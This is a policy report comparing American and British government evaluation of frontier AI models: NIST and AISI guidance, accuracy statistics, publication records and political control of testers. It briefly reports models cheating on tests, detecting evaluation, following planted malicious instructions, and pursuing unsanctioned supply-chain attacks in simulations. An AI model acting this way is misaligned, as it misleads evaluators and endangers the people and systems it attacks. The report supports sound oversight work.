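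AI 800-1 covers how a developer assesses what harm a model could do and decides whether to delay its release. AI 800-2 covers whether a benchmark score means what the evaluator thinks it means, which matters as much for choosing a customer service chatbot as for measuring hacking ability. NIST says better evaluation helps with buying AI, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during federal procurement. This fits the AI Action Plan, which called for guidance that agencies could use for their own tests. Federal contracts might eventually give AI 800-2 more force than NIST could alone.

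The consultation closed on 31 March 2026. In July the Network's document still linked to the first draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments, but some authors have released theirs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into how reliable AI agents are. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommended that NIST plan for readers such as insurers and certifiers, who may rely on a score without understanding how testers produced it.

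The change of administration therefore affected the subject of the guidance more than its technical content. AI 800-1 also called for reproducible evaluations, and both documents are voluntary. But American guidance has advanced on how to measure a model and stalled on when a developer should hold one back.

### AI 800-3: what an accuracy score refers to

In February 2026, CAISI and another part of NIST published the report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). According to the report, evaluators often give a single accuracy figure without explaining whether it measures "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in the test, or "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

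Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions ten times, and always gets the same 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no sign of any uncertainty. But the 100 questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked. If they are a random sample, the standard error of the generalized accuracy is

√((B + W/k) / n),

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of attempts at each, B is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Here B is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and W is zero, so the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. More attempts at the same questions would not narrow it, because all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

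Safety testers usually want to know a model's generalized accuracy, since attackers will not limit themselves to the 100 tasks in the test. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST also demonstrated generalized linear mixed models, a broader version of the item response method that CAISI used to rank DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across 22 AI models and three benchmarks, the broader method often gave narrower error ranges than simple averages, but it depends on more assumptions about the data.

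The method can also reveal differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to the same question tended to vary more between attempts on one set than on the other. This matters to a tester who counts the best of ten attempts, because retrying helps only if the model is inconsistent.

### AISI's papers and tools

AISI first published guidance on evaluating safeguards in February 2025, when it proposed principles for testing protections against misuse. In May it added a worked example in the form of a safety case, which it defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. A template from November 2024 covers one possible part of such an argument, the claim that a system cannot carry out cyberattacks.

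Safety cases partly resemble AI 800-1, in which NIST asked developers to document why they thought they had managed a risk adequately. A safety case also connects each piece of evidence to a claim, which makes it easier to see which claims are weakened if a test turns out to be unreliable. AISI's 2024 plans for safety cases focused on loss of control and autonomy, which AI 800-1 leaves out.

UK AISI reached some of the same statistical ideas before NIST. In May 2025 it released HiBayES, a framework for analysing evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models. Like NIST's closely related mixed models, these separate the variation between groups of questions or models from the variation within them. AISI then released a method for checking how reliable language models are as graders. In 2026 it released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops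 where they are precise enough, which could save a lot of money on long cyber tests.

Much of AISI's influence comes through software. A team that adopts Inspect also adopts many of AISI's choices about how to run agents and record their work, even if it has read no guidance. CAISI already runs some of its tests on Inspect, so these informal standards have reached the US faster than any document. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which it offers to other organisations as a model for "building their own AISI".

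On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It covers the challenges facing frontier companies, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how AISI will work with industry and others to develop them. AISI cannot require companies to adopt these practices. But British guidance now addresses the companies' own conduct again, as *Emerging processes* did in 2023, while the comparable American document has stalled.

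### The two sets of guidance, step by step

At most steps of an evaluation, the American and British advice is similar:

| Step | NIST | AISI | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | List who could misuse the model, how, and with what harm (AI 800-1) | Work out how an ability could lead to real damage | Agreement on misuse; AI 800-1 is silent on loss of control |
| Task choice | Consult experts; start with cheap tests and follow up worrying results (AI 800-1) | Start with automated tests; follow up with manual work and expert trials | Agreement |
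| Settings | Get the model's best performance and allow for attackers who could do better (AI 800-1) | Run structured elicitation experiments, with large token budgets for cyber tasks | Agreement on paper; some conflict in practice |
| Analysis | State which accuracy the score measures; consider mixed models (AI 800-3) | Use hierarchical models, check automatic graders and read transcripts | Agreement |
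| Reporting | Document methods in enough detail to reproduce them; withhold what could endanger the public (AI 800-1) | Record which elicitation methods worked and which did not; keep some results private | Agreement in principle; different amounts published |

The conflict over test settings is partly between American guidance and American practice. AI 800-1 tells developers to elicit as much capability from a model as they can, but CAISI usually gave the Chinese models a standard agent and a modest budget to keep its rankings fair. The advice in AI 800-1 is therefore closer to AISI's cyber tests than to CAISI's published ones.

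AISI also uses a different term, "capability elicitation", for what AI 800-2 calls "performance optimisation". This is a small problem while both institutes know that the terms mean the same thing, but a company could read the American term as advice about improving its product.

### What the International Network agreed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes describe this as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The new name also omits "safety", a word Britain and the US had dropped from their own institutes' names. The change probably made membership easier for the American government, which wanted technical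 cooperation but opposed global rules.

The Network published a post on consensus and open questions on 12 February 2026, shortly before the AI summit in India. Members then wrote about three of the open questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

- Singapore's institute examined how to test a complete AI system, such as a product with its own data and tools, instead of the model alone.
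- Canada's institute asked what evaluators should share. It favoured as much transparency as possible, except for details such as weapons-related datasets and jailbreak methods.
- France's institute asked what to do with limited time and money. It advised evaluators to decide first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

The Network's first full guidance document followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It draws heavily on both countries' work. Its principles for designing a test follow AI 800-2, much of its advice on elicitation comes from AISI, and it recommends Inspect alongside Moonshot, a testing tool from Singapore.

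The document sensibly recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but decide whether to use identical prompts and settings depending on whether they want to rank models or find their limits. A prompt that suits one model may show little about what another can do.

NAAIMES also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final result, because this can easily inflate the score. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five questions for early exploration, 70–80% for adjusting the settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

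These proportions work badly for small tests. With 100 questions, only about 20 might be left for the final score. If the model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. Many cyber benchmarks have fewer than 100 questions. The Network acknowledges the problem in a footnote, calling the percentages a rule of thumb and saying that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

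The institutes agreed on a detailed list of records to keep, including the full inputs and outputs, the exact model version, the company serving the model, the version of the test code and all relevant settings. Evaluators should also record whether safeguards were on. AISI and CAISI would need nearly all of this information to rerun each other's tests. The document does not settle how to count tokens, which is where their practices differ most visibly.

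Other recommendations address misleading scores. Evaluators should check automatic graders against human judgement on a sample of answers, look for cheating, and compare early results with the developer's published scores in case a faulty set-up has lowered the model's performance. They should also report any sign that the model detected it was being tested. A model may detect this without its output showing it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that.

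### What it left open

The document covers only automated language-model tests that already exist in some form, such as public benchmarks, and not how to build new ones. It also excludes red teaming of safeguards, tests of agents, human uplift studies, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. These methods make up most of AISI's assessment of serious risks, and CAISI's cyber tests mainly use agents.

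That makes the agreement less impressive than it first appears. The institutes reasonably started with a type of test that new private evaluators can run, since those evaluators are the intended readers. But the text doesn't cover the methods that are hardest to compare between the UK and US, such as a 32-step attack by an agent or a specialist's search for a jailbreak. The Network plans further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

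It is also unclear which recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first, and whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice. These questions matter directly to the US because CAISI has a smaller budget.

The document also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

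### Formal standards bodies

In July 2025 NIST released an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as part of its "Zero Drafts" pilot, in which it prepares early texts for standards organisations to develop. BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing* (2025) explains that the outline should complement standards under development at ISO and its partner body for electrical technology, the IEC.

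The outline helps an organisation define its objectives, derive requirements from them and choose suitable tests, but does not specify a test for hacking or weapons knowledge. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) takes a similar approach. It sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment of any kind of AI system, from a simple statistical model to an agent. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

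NIST is also setting up its own tests on data that developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that process both images and text. The unseen data addresses the problem of leaked answers, which AISI tries to avoid with private tasks.

BSI represents Britain at ISO and the American National Standards Institute represents the US, so neither institute controls the outcome there, though NIST and AISI can supply drafts and expertise. National delegations usually take years to agree. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every few months, so a standard that fixed a particular test or token budget would probably be out of date by the time it was published. A NIST official conceded in May 2026 that the agency's standards cannot keep pace with AI, according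 to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). Rules about records and error estimates should last longer, because they do not depend on how capable the models are.

Terminology is now a small additional obstacle. The page for NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* now uses "SI", for super intelligence, but the draft it describes still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. International standards use "artificial intelligence", so American officials will have to translate between the two terms.

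### Common methods without common limits

Technical guidance may well keep converging whatever the two governments say about each other's policies. American and British testers face the same problems: models cheat, graders make mistakes, and a different prompt changes the score. Their solutions are often the same too. AISI's hierarchical models and NIST's mixed models appeared nine months apart, under governments with very different views of AI regulation. This work also continued after the change of administration in Washington. Some of the convergence comes from borrowing tools that work, such as Inspect.

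The objection is that the main decision, how much danger to accept, comes after the measurement, and statistics cannot settle it. A careful trial can show that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure, but not whether that increase is acceptable.

AI 800-1 leaves this choice to each developer, which compares the remaining risk with its own "risk tolerances". NIST suggests adding a margin of safety, because attackers may learn more after release, but does not set its size. Suppose two companies both decide that a model must not complete a certain simulated attack more than 30% of the time, and both measure 22%. Under the guidance, one can require a margin of 5 percentage points and release its model, while the other can require 10 and delay.

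Companies set their own capability thresholds. METR found them in every frontier safety policy it studied in 2024, and it reported that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. Governments said at Seoul in May 2024 that they would develop shared thresholds, but the Network's July 2026 document does not develop any, and none of NIST's 800-series documents sets a common limit for frontier models.

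A shared limit of 30% would mean little if the two institutes gave a model very different token budgets, which is a strong reason to agree on methods early. Defenders of the technical approach can argue from this that measurement has to come first, but it does not explain why work on the limits should wait until the methods are finished. Testers also need to know roughly where the limit is to decide how precise a test must be. If the limit is 30%, a rough test is enough for a model that scores 5%, but even a margin of error of 5 points is too wide for one that scores 28%.

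## Who publishes results, and what the results change

Written guidance does not specify how much danger is acceptable, and neither AISI nor its American counterpart can set that limit for a developer or block a release. An institute that finds a serious flaw can tell the company, inform the rest of the government or publish the finding. In Britain the developer usually decides what to do about it, while in the US the government has sometimes stepped in, with little involvement from its own testers.

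### Repairs by the developer

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, with most major models, and these cards sometimes credit outside testers. Transformer found in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found but none that CAISI had found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's pre-deployment tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

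CAISI may have produced findings that do not appear in the two cards. Both institutes helped Anthropic and OpenAI fix weaknesses in 2025, and CAISI may report its findings in confidence, especially those on national security. It also has far fewer staff than AISI, which alone could explain the difference. Still, a company that credits AISI in its own safety report has confirmed that the test was useful, and CAISI has no such confirmation in either card.

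Trump's June 2026 order could make American findings less useful to developers. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, pointed out in a letter to two White House officials that the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share an assessment with developers and researchers. A company could lend the government its model for 30 days and never learn of a weakness the NSA found. The government would usually have good reason to tell the company, because it wants American systems to be secure, but it might hesitate if the weakness were also useful for spying. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of GPT-6 Astra "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That suggests OpenAI received some feedback, though it would have reason to speak well of the review anyway.

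### Decisions about release

The export control of June 2026, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, is the clearest case of a government acting on worries about a model. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and his former AI adviser David Sacks.

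A finding about safeguards apparently prompted the US restrictions on the models, which lasted 18 days and affected customers worldwide. In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five senators wrote that the Commerce Department had cited a secret security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". AISI had also found vulnerabilities in these models, and Anthropic listed them in its system card and went ahead with the release. It is not publicly known whether the US concern was one of them. If the US finding was similar to AISI's, it had much greater consequences.

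According to the senators, OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. The senators asked officials how they would tell an isolated jailbreak from a vulnerability the company can repair or a capability that makes the risk unacceptable. They also asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and what legal authority officials relied on if they asked for changes to a model under threat of an export control. Without those answers, a developer cannot predict the consequences of a bad test result.

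There seems to be no public case of a British finding delaying a model's release. AISI has more influence inside the government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence. In 2026 the two shared work on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

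In the US, a finding can affect who gets a model first, because the June order gives the government a say in choosing the early trusted partners. A power company chosen as a partner gains time to find and repair its weak points. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish eligibility criteria based on what an organisation does, because companies currently cannot properly judge whether they qualify. In the UK, AISI has no comparable role in choosing who gets early access.

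The US government has also used test results to warn the public, mostly about Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. This is useful to a business choosing a model. In the same press release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one Chinese company cannot support a conclusion that broad, since foreign AI includes British models.

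### Counting the public evaluations

A count of publications shows how the two institutes' records differ. It includes only those whose main purpose is to report test results for a named model, and leaves out methods papers, new benchmarks, surveys of trends and reports on incidents. The UK figures come from AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026. The US figures come from NIST's news list and CAISI's evaluation pages, including two from July 2026. Three joint publications count for both institutes.

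| Year | AISI: American models | AISI: Chinese models | US institute: American models | US institute: Chinese models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026, to October | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The totals are close, at eight and seven, even though AISI has a much larger budget. A different counting rule would change them somewhat, since some AISI posts report results for several models without naming them in the summary. AISI also publishes much more research of other kinds. Its list has nearly 100 posts, while NIST's has about 20 items.

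The institutes differ more in whose models they write about. The American institute has not published an evaluation devoted to an American model since the joint report on o1 in December 2024. Its later publications include scores for American models as comparisons for Chinese ones. The public therefore learns about dangerous abilities in new American models mostly from the companies and the British institute.

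CAISI publishes on Chinese models partly because Trump's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate them. Permission probably matters too, because developers set conditions on testing unreleased American models. The UK's AI Security Institute first published a comparison of named Chinese models in July 2026, so the two institutes' publication records converged slightly in this respect.

Published results have become less detailed. The two joint reports from 2024 and CAISI's first DeepSeek report are long technical documents with full sections on method. Most later publications are web pages that give scores and the main settings. CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, refers readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods. All five of AISI's evaluations from 2026 in this count concern cyberattacks, so the public cannot learn from them how well a particular new model could help with a biological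 weapon.

AISI now publishes faster. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview within six days of the announcement, while the joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after that model's release. Even six days is too late for public pressure to influence a release. The assessment of Kimi K3, however, came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, so the company could in principle still have changed its plans.

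Both institutes keep most of their results private. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, but only five of the publications in this count had appeared by then. AISI says it has tested more than 30 models. Neither figure gives an exact share of results published, because one is a count of evaluations and the other of models, and a single publication can cover several models.

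Summaries partly fill the gap. AISI's December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of evaluations to show the public how quickly abilities and safeguards are improving. The closest American equivalent is a chart in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that uses 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on a single scale of ability. Such summaries help a minister judge how much time is left to prepare, but they are less useful to a hospital that wants to know which company's safeguards are weak. In August 2026 AISI also disclosed the July incident in its own cyber testing.

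### The American halt

In early June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order on early access, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

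The story describes a dispute over who should control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to play a bigger part in the testing. Some other officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

During the halt, CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have applied the halt only to American models, or made exceptions. But by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). The original reason for the halt no longer applied by then, because the administration had finished its testing framework by the start of August.

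Members of both parties objected. Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because open findings help other researchers and have steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the halt. He was particularly concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to publish "as appropriate" under the AI Action Plan.

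That gap seems to have opened before the halt. CAISI published censorship results for DeepSeek in September 2025 and for Kimi K2 Thinking in December, but its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, contains none. The June instruction therefore cannot fully explain the gap. CAISI may have stopped running the test or chosen not to publish the results.

The new testing framework is confidential as well. CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release a review's results or even confirm that it took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to publish the framework. Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce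 key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Directors and reporting lines

The American institute had three leaders between April and August 2026. Collin Burns held the job for four days in April. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July, after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director. Khanna claims at one point in his letter that the White House ousted Fall, but elsewhere he calls the departure a resignation, as does the Associated Press. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

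AISI has changed directors too. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. Adam Beaumont signed AISI's 2025 review as director, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. There is no public sign that ministers forced anyone out, and AISI kept publishing throughout.

The White House's role in running the American institute grew in the same period. CNA, relaying a report by The Information, wrote in October that Lutnick had about six months earlier invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage CAISI. Three senior officials will report to the two if they move to the White House as planned. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to move the institute's leadership closer to where the White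 House makes decisions on AI.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two accounts are consistent, but neither establishes who now approves tests or publications.

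If the plan goes ahead, Cairncross will help supervise the American institute, which he told to stop publishing. His White House office also refused to release the framework documents and reportedly made the September request that kept new American models from AISI. It would then have a say in what the American testers publish, what the public learns about the framework and which models the British testers see.

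### How independent are the testers?

Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, according to the Associated Press. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. The halt has already muted the findings, though the officials behind it seem to have been more concerned with security than with pleasing companies.

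Supporters reply that staff who work close to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this argument, because CAISI was outside the group that decided what to do about Fable and Mythos, and its tests had little influence. Britain also moved AISI closer to the prime minister in 2026, but AISI still publishes from the Cabinet Office, so an institute can get access to decision-makers and keep publishing.

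Publication also helps outsiders see how politicians use a finding. AISI's November 2026 letter to Andy Burnham is public, so anyone can see that his warning of a tipping point went further than his experts did. Outsiders can't make that comparison when an American assessment is classified.

A better argument for secrecy is that publishing a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into a power grid could show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to do well on it. Budd wanted more publication but still called the NSA's expertise critical. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter for executive secrecy overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions in public.

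The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the security argument covers only some of what is now secret. Security is a good reason to hide the tasks in a benchmark or the details of a successful attack, but not to hide the fact that a review took place or what makes an organisation eligible for early access. Outside experts could check the secret material without publishing it, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and this check would take some time and money.

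The main criticism of AISI's independence concerns companies more than politicians. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on the goodwill of the developers whose models it tests. A tester that wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. The usual reply is that developers share more with a tester they trust, so a more confrontational institute would see less.

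AISI's recent publications suggest it can criticise companies and still work with them. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.) In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the incident in AISI's own testing. Neither finding was good publicity for the developer. But outsiders see only the criticism AISI decides to publish, so they cannot know what, if anything, it left out to keep a company's trust.

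CAISI's agreements depend on goodwill in the same way, and OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. It may have done so out of respect for CAISI's staff. A company could also prefer to be tested by a civilian body that cannot block a release rather than by security agencies that might slow one down.

Congress could protect CAISI, the American institute, from sudden changes by writing it into law, as H.R. 9363 would do. Transformer describes a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would leave NIST and license private auditors. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, so the draft would make tests harder to avoid without requiring anyone to act on the results.

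### Can anyone check whether the institutes agree?

To check whether the institutes' practices are compatible, outsiders need both institutes' results for the same model and the settings used in each test. For the newest American models, usually at most one government's results are public. AISI has published findings on GPT-6 Astra, for example, but the US government's review of the model is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the two governments agreed completely or one missed something the other found.

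Selective publication can also make agreement look more common than it is. Suppose the institutes test 20 of the same models and reach the same conclusion on 12, or 60%. If they publish all 12 agreements but only two of the eight disagreements, they will appear to agree in 12 of 14 cases, or 86%. This can happen unintentionally, because institutes may hold back conflicting findings until they can explain them and then never publish them. The published agreement on GLM-5.2 is encouraging, but it cannot show how often the institutes' unpublished findings agree.

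The governments can still share a good deal. Information about open-weight models is the easiest to share, because no developer's contract restricts what the institutes exchange. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on Kimi K3 seven weeks after Trump's order, when the American halt was supposedly in force. The institutes could also exchange testing software, fixes for faulty tasks and ways of detecting cheating, since these reveal little about any particular model.

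Results on closed models are harder to compare, because contracts can limit what the institutes share, but a developer that works with both could agree to let them do so. Classified findings would have to pass between officials with security clearance. Britain and the US already exchange secret intelligence, but the June order does not provide for sharing its assessments with an ally.

The institutes could also publish a short annual list of the models that both had tested and say whether their conclusions matched. They would not need to include scores, tasks or attack methods. Outsiders would have to trust the institutes' judgement of what counts as a match, but they would at least learn how often both institutes had tested the same model.
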